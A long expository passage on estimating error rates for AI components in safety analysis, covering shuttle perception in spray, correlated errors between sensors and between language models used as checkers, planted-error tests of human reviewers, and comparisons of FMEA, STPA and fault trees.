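Once the team has its conditions, it can calculate the overall error rate in the same way as for the low sun earlier:

overall rate = sum of (share of encounters in a condition × error rate in that condition).

Suppose that spray makes up 1% of the shuttle's encounters with people, and that the camera system misses 0.1% of people in clear air and 10% in spray. Then

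0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.099% + 0.1% ≈ 0.2%.

Encounters with people standing in spray make up 1% of the total but account for half of all misses, so the system misses these people at 50 times its average rate.

Comparing averages can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong design. If a retrained network misses only 0.05% of people in clear air but 12% in spray, its average miss rate falls to about 0.17%, even though it misses a fifth more people in spray than the original did. The shuttle also takes longer to stop in those conditions because the road is wet.

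The National Academies recommend dividing the intended operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with lower error rates where errors would cause more harm. Developers can weight errors in training accordingly. A separate team should collect the test data, because people who overlooked a condition such as spray when collecting training images will probably overlook it again when collecting test images.

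Conditions also occur together. In a driving simulator, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that dense fog and low light degraded detection significantly when objects were also partly hidden. The miss rate for spray at night can't necessarily be worked out from the separate miss rates for spray and for night. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and no team will measure them all equally well.

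### What a test without misses can show

If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the 95% upper bound. For small p it is close to

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 3,000 encounters, the team can therefore claim an overall miss rate below about 0.1%, as long as the test has the same mix of conditions as the service.

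The claim for spray is much weaker. A test of 3,000 ordinary encounters includes only about 30 in spray, so the upper bound on the miss rate there is about 3/30, or 10% (the exact bound is 9.5%). A detector that misses one person in ten in spray would still have about a 4% chance of missing no one in those 30 encounters. To show a miss rate below 0.1% in spray, the team would need 3,000 encounters in spray, or about 300,000 in ordinary service.

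These numbers are calculated as if each encounter were independent of the others. The team learns much less from thirty encounters on one wet afternoon, with the same lorries and the same light, than from thirty on different days. Counting each video frame as a separate encounter is even worse, because ten frames of one person in one second are almost the same picture.

The standard's example of a road test applies the same reasoning to distance, as Betschinske and colleagues show. Automatic emergency braking must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one such collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the test would have to cover 3 million kilometres without a single false braking. If one occurs, the test has failed, and the team may not drive further to improve the result. The team can plan from the start to allow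 one, but must then drive 4.7 million kilometres.

A team can shorten the test by estimating the frequency of the condition separately from the error rate in it. If the shuttle's makers accept one miss in spray per 10,000 hours, and a shuttle meets a person in spray once every 10 hours, the detector may miss one such person in 1,000. Showing this on the road would take 30,000 hours without a miss. The same 3,000 encounters would take 100 hours on a test track with a dummy and a hose, at two minutes each. But the frequency is also an estimate, so if the team has 95% confidence in each figure, it can have only 90% confidence in the combined result.

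The saving depends on the hose causing the same misses as a lorry. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that a detector that withstands artificial blur may still fail when motion or poor focus causes the blur, even though the pictures look alike. Betschinske and colleagues used their own judgement to assess ten ways to reduce road testing, and concluded that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The supplier Continental funded the work and would benefit from shorter tests, so the conclusion does not look self-serving.

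### The same calculation for a language model

For a language model, the operating conditions are features of the request and of the material that comes with it. For example, before the model that runs commands on a company's servers deletes an old database, it reads the request and earlier messages, the company's deletion rules fetched by a search program, and a tool's list of the programs that still use the database. The figures in this example are invented.

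| Condition | Share of requests | Error rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Very long history of messages | 5% | 4% | 0.20% |
| Search fails to find the right rule | 3% | 15% | 0.45% |
| Tool returns only part of its list | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |

The average error rate is 1.5%, and a tenth of the requests account for 70% of the errors. These shares can change quickly even when the model doesn't, as Anthropic found when a routine server change greatly increased the number of misrouted requests.

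A model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so when the message history is long, the surrounding program may drop the oldest messages. If one of them said to keep the March copy, the model never receives that instruction. A model may also overlook a sentence it did receive when thousands of irrelevant ones surround it.

When the right document is missing, a language model may still write a fluent answer from the wrong one. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), language models derive safety requirements from documents that a search program retrieves. In one example, about cameras in rain, the evaluation marked the retrieved passages of ISO 21448 as irrelevant but the answer as consistent with them. A check that only compares answers with the retrieved text would have passed this answer, so the team has to test the search separately.

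If the tool returns the first 50 of 80 programs, with a note at the end that there are more, the model may misread the partial list as complete and conclude that nothing important uses the database.

An ordinary test of 1,000 requests would contain only 20 with a partial list, and even with no errors among those 20, the error rate on such requests could be as high as 14%. The engineers can remove a document or shorten a list whenever they like, so unlike the shuttle's makers, they don't have to wait for rain to run their trials. They can run 3,000 of them, though the requests must be varied for the result to mean much.

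Testing a language model takes varied requests as well as repeated runs. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A request that fails in 10% of runs will pass a single run 90% of the time and ten runs in a row 35% of the time, so one run per request can hide a weakness. But 100 requests with ten runs each are not equivalent to 1,000 independent trials. If some kinds of request always fail and others never do, a test with no failures shows only that the first kind probably makes up less than 3% of requests, the same bound that one run of each request would give.

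### How well error can be predicted before release

Predictions are most reliable for conditions in which the team can collect data. The National Academies describe plotting a component's accuracy against the amount of training data and using the curve to estimate how much more data it would need to reach a target accuracy. If the miss rate in spray is still falling as the team adds photographs of spray, more photographs should help. The prediction is less reliable when the photographs come from a simulator, because a network trained on simulated images may do worse on real ones.

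When an operating condition is missing from training, the direction of the change in error rate is easier to predict than its size. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes, fell by up to 62.9% at night. This does not mean that the detectors missed 62.9% of people. The weakest detector kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average over the four conditions.

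A drop was predictable, but these figures would not give the shuttle's miss rate. Mahin and colleagues attribute the drop solely to the change of conditions, but the clear images came from one dataset and the others from a second, and datasets often also differ in camera, location and mix of objects. Some of the groups are also tiny. Buses appeared to be the most sensitive to conditions, but the test images contained only 23 buses in fog, so detecting one more or one fewer would change the detection rate by over four percentage points.

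Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether an error target met in one condition still holds in another. They used lidar detectors for cars, each made of several networks, and discarded detections on which the networks disagreed too much or had too little confidence. They chose the cut-off so that wrong detections stayed below a set share of those accepted, then applied it unchanged in other conditions. When they treated every frame as independent, the target failed in some of the moves from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, and from one trained detector to another. But frames within a recording are similar, so whole recordings must be counted instead. When they did this, their two public datasets were too small to show that any target had been met or missed.

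Some cut-offs met the target in the new condition, but only by also discarding most of the correct detections. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty scores separate right from wrong detections did not fall in rain, so it would not have shown that the cut-off had stopped working. Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another condition only after a test there.

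Labels such as "rain" and "night" also leave some errors unexplained. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sets out to predict a detector's errors from the weather, the scene, the time of day and image properties such as brightness. One error in its data occurred on a motorway image labelled clear, daytime, not blurred and not low in contrast. A team that tested only listed conditions such as rain and night would have had no reason to check images like this one.

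If the shuttle's makers cannot collect enough encounters in spray, they can keep the vehicle off the road in heavy rain. ISO includes such functional restrictions among the possible measures. The restriction reduces the share of encounters in spray, but not to zero, because a street can stay wet for an hour after the rain stops.

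## From component errors to system failures: backups and human checks

In the fault tree for the shuttle's first design, someone in the lane is in danger if the detector outputs no box, the lidar reports no object and the supervisor does not press "stop". The team can calculate how often this will happen from the error rate for each condition, but only if it also knows which errors tend to occur together.

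### Two sensors in the spray

Under an OR gate, an analyst can add the probabilities of the causes, provided they are small. Under an AND gate, the analyst multiplies them, which is correct only if the causes are independent. In the earlier example, in which spray makes up 1% of encounters, the camera system's average miss rate was 0.199%. Suppose the lidar misses 0.2% of people in clear air and 10% in spray, for an average of 0.298%. Multiplying the averages gives

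0.00199 × 0.00298 ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 joint misses per million encounters. Calculating each condition separately gives a very different answer.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Spray | 1% | 10% | 10% | 100 |

The total is 102 per million, about 17 times more. Multiplying the averages doesn't account for spray impairing both sensors in the same encounter.

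The second calculation still assumes that the two sensors err independently within each condition. Suppose half the spray is light, with each sensor missing 1% of people, and half is heavy, with each missing 19%. Each sensor still misses 10% on average in spray, but the total rises to 183 per million. The team could divide spray into finer categories, but each would have fewer encounters from which to estimate a rate.

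Engineers call the search for such links common cause analysis. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes a program for building fault trees, calls this analysis a necessary step of safety assessment. Its example is an engine that bursts and throws debris into several parts of an aircraft at once. An analyst can enter the burst in the program as a separate event that triggers the other faults. The shuttle team can enter spray in the same way.

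A team that overlooks a common cause of failure may underestimate a system's failure rate even when its data are good. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work on a BMW system for motorway traffic jams, gives the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Assuming the sensors fail independently, and allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure rate of the combined system is 11 per million encounters. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate. But suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that blinds two sensors at once. The true rate is then about 110 per million, and there is a 90% chance that the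 condition never occurred in the 1,000 encounters.

The framework's example of such a condition is a stationary object, which radar and lidar may both fail to distinguish from the background. BMW's remedies include estimating each sensor's performance separately for each scenario and training the sensors' networks on separate data.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for the effect of shared errors. If two components have the same small error rate p, and their errors have a correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), both err at a rate of about

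ρp + p².

The first term dominates unless ρ is as small as p. The correlation between camera and lidar misses over all the shuttle's encounters is only about 0.04, but this is enough to produce the 17-fold increase.

Correlations between neural networks' errors can be much higher. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. The errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate ones. Giving the two networks different architectures made almost no difference. Even among the images the networks were least certain about, the correlation was still about 0.25 with separate training data, so sorting cases by difficulty did not make the errors independent. Training the networks to err on different images could remove the correlation but made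 each network less accurate.

These were simple networks with error rates of about 10% to 30%, and none of the experiments compared a real camera with a real lidar. It is reasonable to think that such different sensors would fail together less often. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that in bad weather a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar tends to report objects that are not there, because particles in the air reflect its pulses. If so, misses by the two sensors are still nearly independent. In the shuttle, however, software that filters out reflections from droplets might also filter out a person behind them. The team can find out only by recording both sensors in the same encounters. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so having a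 backup does not reduce the amount of data the team needs.

### A chain of steps

When a job consists of many steps and all of them have to succeed, one error is enough to spoil it. Suppose a language model moves a database to a new server in 20 steps and performs each correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

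For 99% of jobs to succeed, the model could make only about one error in 2,000 steps. A check after each step that repaired half the errors would raise the success rate from 82% to about 90%.

Shared causes of error make a chain of components more reliable. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of jobs, the other 99% would succeed. An analyst who wrongly assumes that errors are independent will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about a chain and too optimistic about a backup.

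### When the backup is another model

The company might have a second language model approve every command. In the earlier example, the first model erred on 1.5% of requests. If the second erred equally often but independently, both would be wrong on about 0.02% of requests. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, both would be wrong on about 0.9%, so the second model would stop only about 40% of the first one's errors.

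In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models in one collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models in another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and designs. Replacing a pair of models with more accurate ones would therefore reduce the number of errors, but the two might share a larger proportion of those that remain.

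These percentages show how often comparing two models' answers would fail to reveal the error when both are wrong. They do not measure how often both are wrong. When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues found that models overrate weaker models in this way.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and it attributes some of the agreement between models to flaws in the test. But flawed answer keys are probably not the main explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that required numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Removing the 5.5%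 of questions with doubtful answer keys changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Copies of the same model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies that forecast the same events. The number of independent forecasters to which N copies are equivalent is

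N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 1.4 for ten copies.

Forecasts may exaggerate the problem, since an event that surprises everybody produces the same error in every forecaster. Question tests also do not give the correlation for server commands, so the company would have to measure it on its own requests. The evidence from those tests is still a good reason to prefer a different kind of safeguard, such as a hand-written rule that blocks the deletion of any database in use. A program that applies such a rule does not misread instructions, although it may have bugs.

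### What a supervisor adds

An analyst can treat the shuttle's supervisor as another input to the AND gate, with her own miss rate in each condition. Suppose that, when both sensors miss someone, she stops the shuttle in time in 60% of cases in clear air. In spray she manages it in only 10%, because her video comes from a wet camera too. The joint misses that she fails to stop are then

2 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.9 ≈ 91 per million encounters,

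against 102 without her. A trial in fine weather would have credited her with preventing 60% of the failures, when she actually prevents about 11%.

These figures are invented. To replace them, the team would need a planted-error test, which puts known errors before the people who are supposed to catch them. The developers of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the radiotherapy planner whose FMEA ranked human errors high, ran such a test on three of the steps at which clinic staff approve data. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, used errors from that FMEA that had occurred at least once, had a severity score above 3 and could be simulated. The reviewers watched a training video and then worked through the cases in an online meeting. The developers told them that the test was evaluating the system's usability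 and did not mention possible errors.

| Step | Reviewers | Cases for each reviewer | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription, original layout | 4 trainee radiation oncologists | 10, with 2 errors | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Prescription, new layout | 5 new trainees | The same 10 | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | 15, with 3 errors | 83% or 87% |
| Outlines of the anatomy, first attempt | 1 physicist | 10, with 2 errors | 1 of 2 |
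| Outlines of the anatomy, after a restart | The remaining physicists | 5, with 1 error | None |

In the prescription step, two of the four trainees overlooked a wrong choice of lymph nodes. They said the document was too dense, so the team rearranged it by the left and right sides of the body. All five new trainees then found both errors. The new layout plausibly helped, since the first group had identified the problem and the second group preferred the new layout, but the numbers alone are weaker evidence. The two groups had 18 chances to miss an error, eight of them in the first group. Even if the layout made no difference, both misses would fall in the first group about 18% of the time. The second group's ten successes in ten chances are also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

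The test also showed that one score in the FMEA was too low. The analysts had given the error of wrong lymph nodes a detectability score of 2, meaning that someone would almost certainly notice it, and the RPN was only 40. Half of the first reviewers missed it. A score of 7 would have raised the RPN to 140, above the analysts' threshold for action.

In the scan step, four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out all three aloud and clearly understood the danger but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans anyway. That therapist rated their confidence in having done the task correctly at 5 out of 5. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 83%, while its table of results gives 87%. Five therapists with three errors each had 15 chances to catch an error, so the rate can be 80% or 87% but not 83%. Counting only the errors the therapists stopped gives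 80%, which is the more relevant figure for a patient.

Detection was worst for errors in the outlines. The first physicist caught one of two errors before the team found a bug in the software, which showed the outlines as unedited when someone had deleted parts of them. The team fixed the bug and restarted the test with fewer cases, leaving out an error that physicists said was for doctors to catch. Every physicist in the restarted test missed the one remaining error, a set of missing slices. There were at most four attempts after the restart, so the true detection rate could still be as high as about 50%. An earlier conference abstract, *Hazard Testing to Probe Points of Weakness in Automated Planning Tools* (2022), gives a detection rate of 12.5% for this step.

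The physicists said they saw the step as a way to move the case forward, not as a safety check. They also said that outlining was not their responsibility, that they were reluctant to question a doctor's judgement, and that the long document made errors easy to overlook. A process diagram would have shown this step as approval by a trained professional. The team concluded that it could not rely on the step to catch bad outlines and that a radiation oncologist must review the outlines thoroughly before approving the plan.

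### A checklist for reviewers

A team can also try to make reviewers better at finding errors. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) describes a 90-item checklist for reviewing plans made by the same planner, based on professional guidelines and the FMEA. Eight physicists first reviewed ten plans each without the checklist. Five of the ten plans contained errors, and the physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68%). After a two-week break, they reviewed ten different plans with the checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88%). Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the checklist in the second round.

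Most of the physicists found the list too long, so the team cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainee physicists, randomly assigned to work with or without it. The eight without the list caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it caught 21 of 30 (70%). This design avoids the practice effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were unequal because some people in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. Both results favor the checklist, and together they make a modest benefit likely.

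The reviewers probably caught a larger share of the errors than they would in everyday work. Their task was to look for errors, and half the plans contained them, so they had more reason to stay alert than somebody who finds one a year.

Clinics make up for imperfect checks by using several. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* cites work by Ford and colleagues in which most single checks caught fewer than half of all errors, but seven together caught 97%. Seven independent checks that each caught 40% would do the same, because all seven would miss only about 3% of errors (0.6⁷ ≈ 0.03). But reviewers can also miss an error for the same reason. Without the checklist, none of the eight trainees noticed that a plan covered the wrong target, and with it only one of six did. Adding a second trainee with the same gap in experience would catch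 almost no more of these errors.

### Putting wrong perceptions into a simulated vehicle

The fault tree shows whether the shuttle brakes, but not whether a late or misplaced box will lead to a collision. Whole-system fault injection can help answer that. Engineers inject a wrong output directly, rather than flipping bits in a chip, and observe how the vehicle responds.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights while five other cars approached with the right of way. They injected errors into the information passed from perception to control, and compared 9,661 runs with injection switched on against 8,695 without it. Collisions occurred in roughly 1% of the runs without injection. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, and the effect varied widely by type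 of error.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| An existing car is missing | 5.20 |
| A whole region is invisible | 4.92 |
| Cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Cars appear too near or too far away | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The average minimum distance to another car fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, so injection also reduced the safety margin in runs without a collision.

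The overall factor of 3.09 depends on the injection probabilities the team chose, so it does not measure the effect of a single error. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once per run whether to introduce an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. As a result, about four in ten of the runs with injection switched on contained no injected error. The car also had a simple control program, and the team tested only one crossing. A wrong distance might matter much more when a car is following a lorry. The ranking is useful for deciding what to examine next, but the shuttle team would have to repeat the experiment with its own planner and street.

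It would also have to reproduce how long errors last. *The missing link* (2021) points out that a perception component makes errors in single images, but a hazard usually requires a sequence of them. If the shuttle's detector missed a person in 1% of images, independently, it would miss them in five images in a row only once in 10 billion sequences. But if a low sun caused the misses, it would affect all five images, so the rate of five misses in a row could be close to 1%.

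Finally, the error has to occur when it matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the rate of perception misses by the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation at each speed. Its figures for motorway driving imply that about 20% of severe misses coincide with such a situation. This assumes that misses don't depend on speed, which the paper describes as doubtful because the vehicle has to detect objects farther away at higher speeds.

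### Fixing, accepting or forbidding

With these estimates a team can compare each risk with a limit that it set beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calculates the rate of severe injuries as

rate of the scenario × chance that the system fails × chance that nobody else prevents the collision × chance of severe injury.

It illustrates three possible decisions with simplified figures. A tree falling just in front of the car in a traffic jam would cause about 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours even if the system never reacted. This is below the limit of one per billion hours, so the team accepts the risk. For automatic lane changes, the limit might require a failure rate that the planned sensors could not realistically achieve, so the team removes the function. In the third example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, which would cause 2 severe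 injuries per 1,000 hours if the system never reacted. To meet the limit, the system may fail in only one such encounter in 2 million, so the team requires several sensors to share the task.

The shuttle team can compare its options in the same way, leaving the supervisor aside.

| Change | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| Camera misses a tenth as many people in clear air | 100 |
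| Camera misses half as many people in spray | 52 |
| Shuttle avoids nine-tenths of its encounters in spray | 12 |

Suppose each shuttle meets somebody in its lane once every ten hours. The earlier fleet of 1,000 shuttles, driving 4 million hours a year, would then have about 41 joint misses a year with no change and about 5 with the restriction on spray. If five is still too many, the team has to combine measures or keep the shuttle off the street. The large improvement in clear air would barely reduce joint misses, although it would help the person at the kerb, whom the planner recognises only through the camera.

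The calculation depends on having the causes right. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, give an invented example in which a camera misses fewer objects when the light is bright. This happens because the weather affects both the light and the camera, while bright light on its own makes detection worse. An engineer who saw only the correlation might have the software brighten the images, which would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Adjusting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. Gansch and colleagues recommend replacing the fault tree with a network that can represent such links. The network needs more data than a tree, and its results still depend on experts identifying the causes correctly.

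The company's cheapest option may be to forbid the language model on its servers from deleting anything itself. If the model can only propose deletions and a person carries them out, a wrong command does no damage unless that person accepts it. The company would then need to test whether the person catches planted errors.

All these decisions concern errors that somebody has already listed. Nascimento and colleagues injected six types of error, and their results cover only those six. In the radiotherapy studies, the planted errors and much of the checklist came from the same FMEA, so the checklist included the kinds of error the team had planted. The gain from 68% to 88% is therefore little evidence about errors missing from the FMEA, and a reviewer working through a list might even pay less attention to anything else. The software bug that interrupted the outline test had not been planted.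 The team found it by chance when they ran the test, so it can't be used to estimate how many other unplanted errors remain.

Using planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain may give too low a number. The analysts can plant only errors they have imagined, and reviewers with similar training may find those easier to spot than the rest. Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 40 planted errors and also find 7 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were 8 in total and one is left, but if they catch real errors at a lower rate, more remain.

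## Choosing the method, the analysts and the tools

Finding failures that the analysts never imagined requires analysing the same system again, with another method or other people, and comparing the results. Few researchers have done this, and most of them studied systems without AI.

### Three methods in the hands of students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA on three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so an unusually able group or easy system could not favour one method throughout. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method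 and two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of safety requirements for its software.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the true items that a method finds. Here it means each method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote down. The three figures add up to 100%, so the count must include duplicates unless no two methods produced the same requirement. The measure therefore compares the lengths of the lists. It does not show how many of the necessary requirements each method produced, or whether STPA's lists contained everything on the others.

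STPA's lists were about 36% longer than FMEA's but took 23% more time, so STPA produced only about 10% more per hour. It may have produced more with more time, since its average time nearly filled the two-hour slot. The share of types found is a better measure, because it counts ten versions of one requirement only once, and STPA led FMEA by seven percentage points on it. Part of the classification came from Leveson's book on the theory behind STPA, which may have favored STPA. The differences in what the methods found were statistically significant, but each group submitted one joint list per task, so the result is based on nine lists, three for each method.

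The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but such opinions are a poor guide to results. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013), 18 people from industry and academia rated a newer kind of fault tree clearer, more consistent and easier to maintain than the ordinary kind. They did not produce significantly more correct solutions with it.

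### What FMEA and STPA each found alone

Two lists of the same length can contain quite different things. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods' lists item by item for a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. The system has a camera and a radar, but neither analyst treated the object detection as a learned component. Sulaman, a doctoral student, had already done the STPA for an earlier study. Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, did the FMEA without seeing Sulaman's results. By their rough estimate, both analyses took about the same time.

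FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards were also covered by STPA, and only FMEA identified the other eight. Two STPA hazards each covered two FMEA hazards, so those 13 corresponded to 11 STPA hazards, and only STPA identified the remaining 11. Together, the two methods identified 30 different hazards.

Only STPA identified three ways the car could brake unnecessarily. This fits the method, which requires the analyst to ask when giving each command would be unsafe. Only FMEA identified a failed changeover between automatic and manual braking, poor operating system performance, and an attacker impersonating a sensor. An ordinary FMEA doesn't prompt the analyst to consider attackers, but Beer had recently co-written a paper on security testing. Because only one analyst used each method, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that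 of the analyst.

The *STPA Primer*, a guide to the method, states that STPA identifies all the causes that other techniques identify, and more. The eight hazards that only FMEA found are evidence against this, at least for STPA as one competent person applied it. If every such miss could be blamed on the analyst, no experiment could refute the claim. For the hazards that both methods found, STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed or missing signals. When Sulaman and colleagues sorted the hazards into types, such as software errors and component failures, they saw no major difference between the methods.

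Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves too little human input. But if a driver presses the brake pedal during automatic braking, the system switches off for that encounter, so pressing the pedal too lightly seems an obvious example of a human error that could cause a hazard.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, compared older and newer methods for the digital controls of nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method covered all the hazards, and suggested combining two established ones rather than inventing another. Engineers have since developed a procedure for nuclear plants that combines STPA with fault trees. People also sometimes credit the institute's work with showing that STPA found a scenario that had occurred at a plant. That would be better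 evidence than a count of findings, but the claim deserves little weight without details showing that the analysts did not know about the event, that everyone had the same documents, and that the list of findings was short enough to make a chance match unlikely.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also considered STPA and expects that the method could simplify reviews because it ties the analysis closely to the regulations. The participants who knew other methods had already run into their limits, so they may have been more open to an alternative.

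None of these comparisons shows which method prevents more failures. Students with two hours of training may gain more from a method with step-by-step questions than experienced engineers would. A system simple enough to explain in a short video has few of the interactions that Leveson designed STPA for. Counting hazards also gives equal weight to one that would injure someone in the first month and one that would never occur.

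### How far two teams agree

The choice of analysts may matter as much as the choice of method. The two hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues recruited in 2009 belonged to the same English hospital trust, used the same method to analyse the use of the same two antibiotics, and divided the process into the same five main steps. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 (34%) were on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they set different priorities. In the car study, by comparison, 62% of the hazards found with FMEA had a counterpart in the STPA results, even though the methods differed. The systems were too different for a strict comparison, but the hospital result makes it hard to attribute a difference between two lists to the method.

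Two teams can agree more closely. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), 13 pharmacists at a hospital in Sri Lanka formed two teams and analysed how their department dispenses medicines to outpatients. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42. The paper reports that 69 of these 90 entries were common to both teams. That would make about 35 shared failures, since each appears on both lists, but the paper's table of results pairs only 24.

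The pharmacists had more in common than the hospital staff in England. They did the same job in the same department, had attended the same workshop on medication safety, and had the same researcher leading their discussions. Even so, the two teams could score the same failure very differently. For a wrong dose or frequency written on a label, one team's RPN was 36 and the other's was 6, on a scale up to 100.

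### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures are on neither. Suppose one team lists 60 failures and another, working separately, lists 50, with 30 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures there are, its 50 must be half of the total, which is therefore 100. In general, for lists of a and b failures with m in common,

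estimated total = a × b / m.

The two teams together listed 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 failures, which leaves about 20 of an estimated 100 unlisted. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second.

| Comparison | First list | Second list | In common | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
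| Invented example | 60 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Antibiotics in England | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 64 |
| Dispensing in Sri Lanka, reported overlap | 48 | 42 | 35 | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Dispensing in Sri Lanka, overlap in the table | 48 | 42 | 24 | 66 | 84 | 18 |
| Collision avoidance, duplicates merged | 22 | 19 | 11 | 30 | 38 | 8 |

None of the studies made these estimates, which are calculated from the published counts. Even if every assumption holds, chance makes them imprecise. With 17 shared failures, the total for the antibiotics could be from about 100 to 190.

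The results also depend on who decides whether two entries mean the same thing. Sulaman and colleagues treated "incorrect input from object detection system" and a row about an erroneous radar and camera as separate entries. Another reader might merge them, which would reduce the estimated total from 38 to 35.

The most important assumption is that the teams find failures independently, and it usually fails in the direction that makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which 50 are familiar to everyone in the field and 50 are obscure. Each team finds 90% of the familiar ones and 10% of the obscure ones, so each lists 50. On average they have 41 in common, nearly all of them familiar. The formula then gives

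50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61.

The two teams have listed 59 failures between them, so the estimate is that two are missing, but the actual number is 41. The mathematics is the same as for the camera and the lidar in the spray. Failures that are hard for one team to think of tend to be hard for the other, and those that neither team could think of do not affect the overlap.

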